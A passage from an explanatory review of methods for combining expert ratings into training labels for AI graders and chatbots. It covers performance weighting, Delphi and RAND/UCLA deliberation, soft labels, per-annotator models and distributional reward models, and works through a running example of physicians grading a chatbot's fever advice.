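Here a = 2 gives the right answer. If the two physicians had read the same test result, a should be 1, because the second opinion would add no evidence. So the right exponent depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which nobody can determine from the probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, could tune its extremizing on hundreds of resolved questions, but a developer with few resolved cases would have to guess the exponent.

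Pushing estimates away from 50% is also wrong when the condition is rare. Suppose 5% of feverish children have a serious infection, and two physicians with separate evidence each put this child's chance at 10%. Both estimates are above the base rate, and the correct combined probability is 19%. The formula with a = 2 gives 1.2%, which is below the base rate. A developer should instead push estimates away from the base rate, here 5%.

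All of these rules combine stated probabilities, but most panels that grade AI systems only vote. A three-to-two vote looks like a 60% probability but doesn't give the same information. Suppose instead that all five physicians had said an answer was 60% likely to be safe. Starting from even odds, the combined probability would be 60% if they had relied on the same evidence and 88% if each had separate evidence.

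### Performance weights on new questions

Weights based on a set of seed questions should do well on those same questions. Colson and Cooke found that the weighted panel had a better combined score than a panel with equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. The important test is how the weights do on other questions. The quantities a study set out to estimate seldom become known, so researchers usually hold back some seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and score the panel on the ones they held back.

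Clemen (2008) raised this problem in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine. Chance alone would give at least nine wins about 21% of the time. In his reply, Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of at least 20 wins by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of at least 21. The correct figure is about 0.005. The evidence is weaker than either figure implies because the 26 comparisons came from only 13 panels.

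Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with coin tosses. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second, and the weighted panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.

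The example depends on the exact balance of heads and tails. With random tosses, the removed toss is independent of the others, and the remaining tosses favour the right side as often as the wrong one. The example does show that weights based on a few lucky answers can do worse than equal weights. Colson and Cooke's complaint about instability is stronger, because removing a single seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

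Later tests used more data. In 2008, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but a year later they found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke doubt both results because Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani ran the most thorough test in *The effect of the number of seed variables* (2014). They tried every possible way to divide the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45 of the studies.

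Colson and Cooke applied the same code, with some errors corrected, to the 33 newer studies. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries. Their combined score averaged 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights. In one study, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weights did worse no matter how many questions the analysts used to set them.

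Cooke invented the method and has a stake in these results, so it helps that Eggstaff and colleagues found much the same. Performance weights usually do better by this measure, though by much less than they first appear to.

On new questions, performance-weighted panels outscored equally weighted ones despite being less well calibrated. Their calibration score was about three-quarters as high, but their information score was twice as high, so the product of the two scores was higher. This is awkward for the view that experts should get more weight for being well calibrated. Someone who needs a narrow estimate of sea-level rise may accept the poorer calibration, but a developer who wants probabilities that a model can safely learn from might prefer equal weights.

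Much of the benefit may also come from asking experts for ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data from 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 46% over averaging their medians. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. A developer who can't write good seed questions could still get most of that gain by asking experts for a low and a high estimate as well as a median.

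### From seed questions to grading answers

The tests above show that skill carries over from some seed questions to others in the same set, but it may not carry over much further. In a 1988 study, Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs found that performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance on questions from the experts' own field. Seed questions for a fever panel should therefore be about feverish children, preferably the kinds of cases that parents describe to chatbots.

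Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried the idea under close to ideal conditions. Their experts were language models answering multiple-choice questions, and a fifth of the questions in each subject served as seeds for the rest. They replaced Cooke's score with a simpler one, in which

weight is proportional to e^(average log of the probability given to the right answer).

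This produces much smaller differences in weight than Cooke's formula. A model with an average of −0.2 gets 1.65 times the weight of one with −0.7, while Cooke's formula gave Expert B 60 times the weight of Expert A.

With three strong models, the weights made little difference. On the easier of two tests, the weighted panel was right 94.0% of the time and a majority vote 94.2%. With seven models of mixed quality, the weighted panel reached 87.8% on the harder test, compared with 84.2% for a majority vote. The best single model scored slightly higher than the panel, at 88.0%, but made confident mistakes on 3.3% of questions, compared with the panel's 1.8%. As with the crowd workers in Ghiasvand and colleagues' experiments, weighting helped most when the panel's members differed greatly in quality. Zheng and Zhang combined the models' answers at test time and did not train a model on the result,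 so their experiment doesn't show how weighting would affect a training target.

Calibration may be the wrong thing to reward in training. Cooke's reply to Clemen describes two imaginary forecasters who each give 1,000 daily probabilities of rain. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days when she says 5%, 15% of the days when she says 15%, and so on up to 95%. The second gives the same range of probabilities, but it never rains when he says less than 50% and always rains when he says more. A standard scoring rule that scores each forecast separately gives the second forecaster the higher score, 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke regards this as a defect of such rules, because the second forecaster's probabilities are wildly inaccurate.

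A developer who needs yes-or-no labels should prefer the second forecaster. His forecasts give the right label every day when converted to "rain" or "no rain", while the first forecaster's labels are right on 75% of days. The developer can also use the seed questions to learn that the second forecaster's "65%" means "certain" and correct his probabilities, but can do nothing to make the first forecaster's labels more accurate. Yet Cooke's calibration score would give nearly all the weight to the first forecaster.

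The larger difficulty is that part of the physicians' task is evaluative, and those judgments have no true value to be calibrated against. If the physician with the best calibration score would send every feverish child to a clinic, performance weights will also give her more say over how cautious a chatbot should be, though her score is no reason to favor her view on that. A developer could avoid this by asking separately how likely the child is to need treatment and whether the chatbot's answer was cautious enough, and applying the weights only to the first question.

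### Weighting experts without an answer key

Sometimes no question with a checkable answer resembles the real task, as when experts assess the tone of a reply or the promise of a business plan. Researchers have proposed several ways to find the better judges anyway, each of which relies on an assumption instead of known answers.

David Weiss and James Shanteau's index, published in 2003, looks at each expert alone. They reasoned that a good judge must give different ratings to different cases and the same rating to the same case when it comes back. Their index is

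variation in ratings between different cases / variation in ratings of the same case.

A physician who gives every answer three out of five scores zero on the index, and one who rates at random effectively scores zero too, after adjusting for chance differences. But a physician who rates answers by their length would score very well. Weiss and Shanteau considered consistency and discrimination necessary for expertise but did not claim they were sufficient. The index therefore works best for removing careless raters. It also requires experts to grade some cases twice, which the physicians in HealthBench never did.

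Ralf Kurvers and colleagues (2019) proposed giving more weight to experts whose decisions resemble those of other experts. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the expected agreement between two experts is

0.5 + 2 × (accuracy of one − 0.5) × (accuracy of the other − 0.5).

An expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with colleagues who are right 70% of the time on 66% of cases, while an expert who is right 60% of the time will agree with them on 54%. Similarity therefore indicates accuracy, and Kurvers and colleagues confirmed this in data on breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge. The method assumes that the experts are right more often than not. If the colleagues were right only 40% of the time, the 90% expert would agree with them on 42% of cases and the 60% expert on 48%, so the weaker expert would get more weight. As with Dawid-Skene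 weights, a physician from a minority school of thought would get less weight for disagreeing.

*Peer prediction* began as a way to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. In the version that Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005, each rater's payment depends on how well her report predicts another rater's. Suppose physicians pass 75% of answers overall, and everyone knows that a second physician will pass 80% of the answers the first one passed and 60% of those the first one failed. If a physician reports a fail, she is paid as if she had forecast a 60% chance that her colleague will pass the answer. A physician who thinks the answer should fail also expects a 60% chance that her colleague will pass it, so she expects to earn the most by reporting a fail.

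Later researchers have used scores of this kind to weight forecasters. The scheme assumes the developer knows how the experts' opinions are related, and that the other experts are honest. If all the physicians passed every answer without reading it, each would predict her colleagues perfectly and, in this example, earn more than by being honest. Even when everyone is honest, the score measures how well an expert's judgments predict other people's. This is a good guide to accuracy only if the truth is the main thing the experts' judgments have in common.

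Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) developed a method that can choose a minority's answer over the majority's. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer. Across tests that included state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

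The method assumes that people reason about others from a shared picture of the world, and that people who are right are better at predicting how many will disagree with them than people who are wrong. Suppose 60% of a large panel of physicians pass the fever answer and expect 90% of their colleagues to pass it too. The other 40% fail it and correctly expect 60% to pass it. The average prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, so "fail" is surprisingly popular, with 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 22%. If the dissenters have noticed a danger that the others missed, the method has found the right answer. But if they simply hold a stricter standard, the method still chooses their answer, because the majority underestimated how many of their colleagues were stricter.

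## The view that experts should confer before they are counted

Advocates of deliberation want the experts to confer before their votes are counted, because a weighting formula takes each expert's answer as given. If one of the five physicians gave the fever answer a failing grade because she missed its list of warning signs, a formula could at best discount her vote, but a colleague could point out the list.

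Physicians may also read the word "acceptable" differently until someone asks what it means. And they may know different things, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Suppose the chatbot recommends a dose of a syrup. One physician knows that the manufacturer has doubled the syrup's strength, but she doesn't check the dose. Another checks the dose and finds it just within the limit for the old strength. Neither sees a danger, so both pass the answer, and so do the other three. A short conversation between the first two could reveal that the dose is too high, but no method of weighting the five votes could, because they are all passes.

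Norman Dalkey, who helped invent the best-known procedure for deliberation, notes in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one of its members, but also at least as much misinformation. The procedure determines which ends up in the group's answer. Dalkey thought ordinary meetings were a poor procedure because the people who talk most are not usually the ones who know most, much of the talk has little to do with the problem, and members feel pressure to conform.

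### The Delphi method

Dalkey and Olaf Helmer worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where they developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe it as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. A facilitator runs it as follows:

1. Send every expert the same questions, and collect their answers and reasons privately.
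2. Calculate the median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and compile the reasons without names.
3. Send this summary to everyone and ask for new answers. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, experts outside the middle half must either defend their answers or reconsider them.
4. Repeat until the answers converge or stop changing, then report the median of the final answers.

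Each feature is meant to correct a fault of meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members, and the facilitator's summary cuts out irrelevant talk. The median takes account of everyone's opinion without requiring anyone to agree, so opinions may still differ widely at the end.

In the first experiment, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need for a devastating attack on the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360.

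### The fever answer in two rounds

Suppose the developer asks the five physicians to rate the fever answer from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 9 (clearly acceptable).

| Physician | First rating | Reason | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | It lists the warning signs clearly | 8 |
| B | 8 | Needless visits also do harm | 8 |
| C | 7 | The advice is sound and easy to follow | 6 |
| D | 3 | It gives no warning signs | 7 |
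| E | 2 | A chatbot should send every such parent to a clinic, and this one didn't even ask if the child was drinking | 2 |

After the first round, the facilitator reports a median of 7, with the middle half of the ratings running from 3 to 8, and passes on the five reasons. Physician D reads A's reason, looks again, finds the list and changes her or his rating to 7. Physician C had not noticed that the chatbot failed to ask about drinking, and lowers the rating to 6. Physician E hasn't overlooked anything and stays at 2.

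The median is 7 in both rounds, so it does not show that D has corrected an error, that C has learned of an omission, or that E still holds a different standard.

Only E's first rating was outside the middle half. If the facilitator had asked only E for a reason, D would never have read the comment that made her reread the answer. On a panel this small, everyone should give reasons. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a textbook guide, adds that facilitators can use the first set of reasons to find information that only some of the experts have. If the physicians had written down what they knew about the syrup, the facilitator could have combined the two facts.

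If D had shared E's view about clinics, the ratings would probably have stayed three to two. Dalkey mentions some evidence that feedback produces very little convergence when people express personal values. A split that lasts several rounds is therefore more likely to come from a difference of standards, although a stubborn expert who is mistaken would also cause one.

### Real-time Delphi and the IDEA protocol

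Conventional Delphi is slow because everyone must finish a round before the next can begin. Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease published a faster version, *real-time Delphi*, in 2006. Experts log in to a website whenever they like, enter an answer, and immediately see the current median, the middle half of the answers and the other experts' reasons. They can revise their answers as often as they want until the organiser closes the site.

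This suits a developer whose physicians work at different hours, but the first to answer can influence the rest, who see their views. The developer should at least hide the group's answers from each physician until they have entered their own rating, and save that rating before they can change it.

In the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts discuss a question between two private estimates. Victoria Hemming, Mark Burgman and colleagues published a practical guide to it in 2018, mainly for ecologists. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the first two. The facilitator then shows everyone the estimates without names and leads a discussion, in which the experts compare evidence and agree on what the question means.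 Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates.

Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the analyst must put their ranges on the same footing before comparing them. Suppose a physician estimates that 50 of 1,000 feverish three-year-olds will need hospital admission and is 60% confident that the number is between 20 and 110. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90 / 60:

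- lower end: 50 − 30 × 1.5 = 5
- upper end: 50 + 60 × 1.5 = 140

The analyst can average the final estimates equally or use Cooke's performance weights, so a developer can combine deliberation with weighting. The protocol works for quantities and probabilities, but is less useful for judging whether a chatbot was cautious enough.

### The RAND/UCLA rule for a divided panel

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted Delphi to judge when a medical procedure is worth doing. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains how to run such a panel. The panellists receive the same review of the evidence and a long list of patient types. Working alone, they rate the procedure for each type of patient from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The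 panel then meets for one or two days. Each member has a sheet showing how the whole panel rated every item on the list, with that member's own rating marked. After discussing a group of items, the members rate them again individually.

Unlike a Delphi facilitator, the moderator lets the experts argue face to face. Fitch and colleagues think good leadership can largely control the bias that Dalkey feared. They advise moderators to ask whether people are picturing different patients, and never to ask a lone dissenter to explain his rating. If members have different patients in mind, they can divide the item and rate each part. For example, a panel could rate the fever answer once for a child who is drinking and once for a child who isn't.

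The moderator does not push for consensus. The second round is there to separate "real" disagreement from "artifactual" disagreement, which comes from fatigue or misunderstanding. Under the classic rule for a nine-member panel, the panel is in disagreement about an item if at least three members rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The researchers then classify each item:

- **Appropriate:** a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement.
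- **Inappropriate:** a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement.
- **Uncertain:** a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement.

A divided panel thus produces a result of its own, which can show researchers where a clinical trial would be most useful.

The classic rule is awkward for other panel sizes, so researchers in Madrid developed one based on percentiles. A panel is in disagreement if

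70th percentile − 30th percentile > 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of their midpoint from 5).

The last term means that ratings near one end of the scale must be more spread out to count as disagreement. For the physicians' first ratings, the percentiles are 7.8 and 3.8, which are 4.0 apart. Their midpoint is 5.8, so the threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 3.55. The panel is in disagreement, and the fever answer is "uncertain" despite its median of 7. For the second ratings, the percentiles are 7.8 and 6.2, only 1.6 apart, and the threshold is 5.35. The answer is now "appropriate", even though E still rates it 2. (The Madrid group tuned the formula on panels of 9, 12 and 15, so its use on five people is an extrapolation.)

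An "uncertain" label can mean that the experts agree benefits and harms are about equal, or that they strongly disagree. A panel whose members all give a 5 gets the same label as one that splits between 1 and 9. A developer should keep these cases apart. Imaging criteria that Penn Medicine publishes have a separate category for the second, "May Be Appropriate (with Disagreement)".

### Deliberation records as training data

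A panel that discusses every case until it agrees, as the retina specialists in Guan and colleagues' test did, gives the developer one label per case. The same discussion could supply several other kinds of training data.

| Record | Possible use in training | Extra expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | Soft labels, or input for the Dawid-Skene model | None, if the panel was going to vote anyway |
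| Reasons | Criteria for a rubric, or written critiques for a model to imitate | Writing time for every expert on every item |
| Changes of mind | Finding first ratings that were mistakes, or pairing a rejected verdict with its correction | A second rating, plus a note on what prompted the change |
| Remaining dissent | Marking an item as divided, or keeping the minority's share in a soft label | A short final statement from each dissenter |

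The first ratings take the least effort to record, but they are also the easiest to lose, because software that stores only an expert's latest answer overwrites them. They are the only votes the experts cast independently. After discussion, four matching votes may all rest on one persuasive comment, so the Dawid-Skene model would treat them as stronger evidence than they are.

Reasons may be the most useful record, because they can show that D made a mistake and E did not. They still need checking before a model learns from them, because a stated reason may not be the real one, as Lin and colleagues' experiment suggested.

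Changes of mind are harder to interpret. D moved from 3 to 7 because she found the list of warning signs, but a physician who changed her score only because she disliked being outnumbered would produce the same two numbers. Both kinds of change probably occur. When Dalkey had students estimate facts from almanacs, the average size of their revisions depended on how far their first answers were from the group's median and from the truth. Asking "What changed your mind?" would help a developer decide which revisions to use as corrections.

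In the RAND/UCLA manual, Fitch and colleagues say that a practised panellist can rate 150 to 200 items an hour and may need 5 to 10 hours to read the evidence, and that more than 2,000 items are hard to manage. At those rates, nine experts rating 2,000 items would spend 90 to 120 hours on the first ratings alone, or about 3 minutes of expert time per item. Adding the reading and a meeting of one or two eight-hour days brings the total to between about 210 and 350 hours, or 6 to 11 minutes per item. These totals exclude the moderator's preparation and the evidence review, which takes at least six months of work if no earlier review exists.

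Chatbot answers would take more of the experts' time, because a physician has to read each conversation in full, while a RAND/UCLA panellist works down a table in which neighbouring items differ by one detail. The obvious way to save time is to discuss only the answers that split the panel. If five physicians each need two minutes to rate an answer and six to discuss it, discussing every answer takes 40 minutes of expert time per answer, while discussing one in four takes an average of 17.5. But the panel would then never discuss the syrup answer, because all five physicians passed it.

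### Consensus and stopping rules

Critics within the Delphi literature object that the procedure can produce artificial agreement. Experts see from the summary where most of their colleagues stand, and those outside the middle half must defend their answers in writing unless they move closer to the median. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that in most cases the spread of opinion narrows with every round. If a facilitator stops once opinions have converged, the agreement may therefore reflect little more than the number of rounds. Nobody could check the final bomb estimates, so their narrow range is not evidence that they were right. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and wanted it replaced with more rigorous questionnaires.

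Panels also define consensus in different ways. One common definition requires 75% of the experts to give ratings in the same range. Only three of the five physicians gave the fever answer a second rating of 7 or more, so there is no consensus by that definition, although there is also no disagreement by the Madrid formula. The word "disagreement" has changed meaning too. *Definition of Consensus* (2024), a supplement to a medical Delphi study, cites the RAND/UCLA manual but uses "disagreement" for scores of 1 to 3. If every member of a panel scored an item 2, that would count as disagreement under the supplement's definition, but the RAND/UCLA researchers would say that the panel agreed.

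There are so many definitions of consensus that researchers who choose one after seeing the ratings can usually find one that gives the result they want. Ivan Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies in 2014. In 86 of them, the researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but they had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of those 86.

Defenders reply that these faults come from how people run panels and can be fixed. Researchers can choose the threshold before anyone votes. For the European RAND/UCLA panels, researchers set a threshold in advance for every panel size from 8 to 16, because they had invited 15 people to each panel and did not know how many would come.

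They can also stop when opinions are stable, whether or not the experts agree. In 1975, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed a test for this. The facilitator counts how many experts gave each rating in two successive rounds, adds up the differences, halves the total and divides by the number of experts. If the result is below 15%, the panel stops. Between the physicians' two rounds, the number of 3s fell by one and the number of 6s rose by one, so the result is (1 + 1) / 2 / 5 = 20%, and the facilitator should run a third round. If nobody changes their rating in that round, the panel ends with E's dissent on record.

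The test can miss changed ratings because it compares only totals. Two physicians changed their ratings, but D's new 7 replaced C's old 7, so the totals show only one change. A developer who stores each physician's ratings can count the individual changes instead. Neither count can show whether people stopped changing their ratings because they were persuaded or because they were tired of arguing, so experiments are needed to test whether conferring makes a panel more accurate.

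## The view that disagreement is part of what a model should learn

In the Delphi example, Physician E could read everyone's reasons and still rated the fever answer 2. A majority label leaves out that opinion. *Perspectivists* want to keep it in the training data, because they think a plain "pass" is inaccurate for a case on which competent physicians differ.

An early version of the argument came from work on medical text. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people to read sentences and mark how two terms were related. One sentence linked a scarring disease to a drug given to patients with kidney failure. Some readers marked the drug as the cause and others marked the disease as a side effect, and both readings are reasonable. Another sentence, which called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, produced no disagreement. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement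 shows how clearly a sentence expresses a relation, and that a single label discards this information.

Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines reduced disagreement without improving the labels, because the guidelines forced people to make choices they didn't believe in. Even medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. A perspectivist about fever advice doesn't need to accept this claim, because whether the child recovers is not a matter of opinion.

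Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the narrower term *human label variation* for differences between labels that are all plausible. She avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that the views can't all hold. She counts slips of attention as errors, so by her definition Physician D made an error when she missed the list of warning signs, while E's objection is variation.

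In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) extend the argument to medicine. They distinguish a weak version, in which developers collect many opinions but may still reduce them to one label, from a strong version, in which developers keep all the opinions through training or testing. Only the strong version conflicts with the views in which the goal is a single answer, because the weak one is compatible with a majority vote or a RAND/UCLA meeting.

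Some of the medical evidence that Cabitza and colleagues cite is weaker than it looks. In one study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of cases. Cabitza and colleagues take this to show that the majority represented the radiologists poorly. But if each radiologist were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on 99.9% of cases and each radiologist would agree with it on about 85%. The result is therefore consistent with treating experts as noisy measurements. Cabitza and colleagues get better support from a study by Schaekermann and colleagues, which found a disagreement rate above 50% in identifying Parkinson's disease that group deliberation could not eliminate.

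### Soft labels and their gradient

Suppose a developer trains an automated grader to output q, the probability that a physician would pass an answer. The grader calculates q from a score z, with q = 1 / (1 + e^−z). If p is the share of the panel that passed the answer, the soft-label loss is

loss = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q).

Training moves the score in whichever direction lowers the loss. The gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the score rises, is simply

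gradient = q − p.

Training raises the score when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. For the fever answer, a soft label sets p to 0.6 and a majority label sets it to 1.

| Grader's current probability of "pass" | Gradient with the soft label | Gradient with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.90 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 | +0.39 | −0.01 |

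Training on the soft label pushes the grader towards 0.6 from either side, while training on the majority label keeps pushing it towards 1, though less and less strongly.

The soft-label loss never reaches zero on a divided case. At q = 0.6 it is 0.67, its lowest possible value, and at q = 0.99 it is 1.85. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, explain this by splitting the loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the panel's votes, which measures how divided the panel is. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the panel's shares. Training can reduce only the second part. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, their distribution is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of some other answer.

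Training on majority labels doesn't always make a grader completely certain. Suppose 60% of physicians would pass a certain kind of answer about fever, and a new panel of five physicians judges each example. About 68% of the panels would pass it by majority vote, so a grader that could not tell the examples apart would learn to predict a pass with probability 0.68. With panels of 101 physicians, that probability would be about 0.98. Larger panels would therefore make a grader trained on majority labels more overconfident about how individual physicians would vote.

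### Training on one vote at a time

A developer can get the same effect with ordinary single labels. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), *Same Target, Different Basins*, one method draws one of the votes at random for each item on every pass through the data. The fever answer then has the label "pass" 60% of the time and "fail" 40% of the time, so the average gradient is

0.6 × (q − 1) + 0.4 × (q − 0) = q − 0.6.

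With this method, individual steps are noisier than with soft labels, especially on the most divided cases, but on average they follow the soft-label gradient. A second method shuffles the five votes once and cycles through them, so that each vote appears once in every five passes. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh had only a few votes per image, both methods did slightly better than soft labels.

Their image networks trained on the data for 200 passes, while developers often fine-tune a language model for only a few. Two passes would use at most two of the five votes. It would be safer to enter the fever answer five times, three times as a pass and twice as a fail. Cabitza and colleagues call this kind of repetition the easiest way to keep every opinion, because it works with existing training software.

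### A separate output for each expert

A soft label records how many physicians dissented but not which ones. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) kept track of who gave which label by giving the model a separate output for each annotator, much as Guan and colleagues had done for doctors grading eye photographs. A shared language model converts a text into a list of numbers, and a small extra layer for each annotator predicts that person's label from those numbers. The loss for each text includes only the annotators who labelled it, so no annotator has to label every text.

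Predicting each expert's judgment separately can help even a developer who wants only the majority's answer, because majority labels can contradict each other. Suppose two strict physicians and one lenient one grade an answer about fever, and two lenient physicians and one strict one grade an almost identical answer. The first answer fails and the second passes, even though each physician has graded consistently. A model with a separate output for each physician avoids having to fit this contradiction, as a model trained on the majority labels must.

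Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the idea on 27,665 social-media posts, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 people. Their model predicted how all 18 would label each post and took the majority. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models, one per person, took seven times as long to train and scored only 53.5, probably because each could learn only from the posts that one person had labelled.

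The method needs many labels from each person. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 training examples, and separate outputs did worse than majority labels on four of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, separate outputs did better on four of the six, although the ranges of results largely overlapped. Such a model would probably have too little data to learn from if each physician graded only a few hundred chatbot answers.

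*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes a less resource-intensive alternative that groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group instead of each person. On several datasets, this method did better than both majority labels and models of individual annotators. For a fever panel, the two stricter physicians might form one group.

If a model predicts each expert's judgment separately, a developer who needs a single verdict can take a vote among the predictions or apply Cooke's weights to them, and can change the rule later without retraining the model. The spread of the predicted votes can also help identify likely errors. In the hate-speech test, the variance of the votes averaged 0.170 when the predicted majority was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, so a developer could send the most divided items to a human.

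### Reward models that output a distribution

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score. *Distributional preference learning*, which Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates a range of possible scores instead. In one version, the model outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve.

A bell curve suits small differences around a shared opinion, but not a panel split into two camps. The physicians first rated the fever answer 8, 8, 7, 3 and 2. The best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 2.6, so 43% of its probability falls on ratings of 4, 5 and 6, which nobody gave.

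Wang, He and colleagues (2026) get around this in *Diffusion Reward Models* by borrowing a method from image generation. They add random noise to a known rating and train a small network to predict the noise from the noisy rating and a language model's representation of the response. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one plausible rating. Repeating this process produces 32 ratings, which can form two or more separate clusters.

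They tested the method on responses that several people had rated from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 28% of the responses had ratings in separate clusters, so a distribution with one peak is often inadequate. The model's samples matched the human helpfulness ratings better than either a single score or the overall distribution of ratings across the dataset. For correctness, the overall distribution did slightly better than the model on two of three measures, even though it is the same for every response.

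The model also produced separate clusters where it should not have, for 38% of the responses on which human raters nearly agreed about helpfulness. The figure was 63% for responses that had both high and low ratings. Separate clusters are therefore evidence of disagreement, but a developer shouldn't assume that each additional cluster represents another school of thought.

Once a reward model outputs a distribution, the developer has to decide how to use it. Wang and colleagues tried ranking responses by

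mean rating − 0.4 × standard deviation.

The fever answer would score 5.6 − 0.4 × 2.6, or about 4.6, so it would lose to an answer that all five physicians had rated 5. The rule penalises answers that divide the panel, even if most members like them. In their tests it improved the choice of responses by less than 0.4 percentage points. The penalty may be sensible in medicine, but the developer should choose it deliberately, because it gives low ratings from a minority more influence than an average would.

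### Three aims for a model that learns from disagreement

A developer who keeps the physicians' disagreement must still decide what the chatbot should tell the parent. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three possible aims. Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Under *Overton pluralism*, it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.) Under *steerable pluralism*, it answers from a particular perspective on request.

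For the fever question, these aims lead to very different chatbots.

| Aim | What the parent gets | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Match the distribution of views | Advice to stay home and watch for warning signs in about 60% of conversations, and "see a doctor today" in the other 40% | Vote shares from a specified group of physicians |
| Present the range of reasonable views | One reply that explains both courses of action and why physicians differ | The reasons for each view, and a rule for which views are reasonable |
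| Follow a chosen view | Advice that follows the policy of the clinic running the chatbot, such as seeing every feverish child under five | Examples of advice that follow each available policy |

Matching the distribution is a poor aim for a chatbot that advises parents, because two parents with equally sick children could get opposite advice by chance. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also acknowledge that a model which copies a population will repeat its common but harmful opinions. The aim makes more sense for an automated grader, where a developer can take an output of 0.6 to mean that physicians would probably split.

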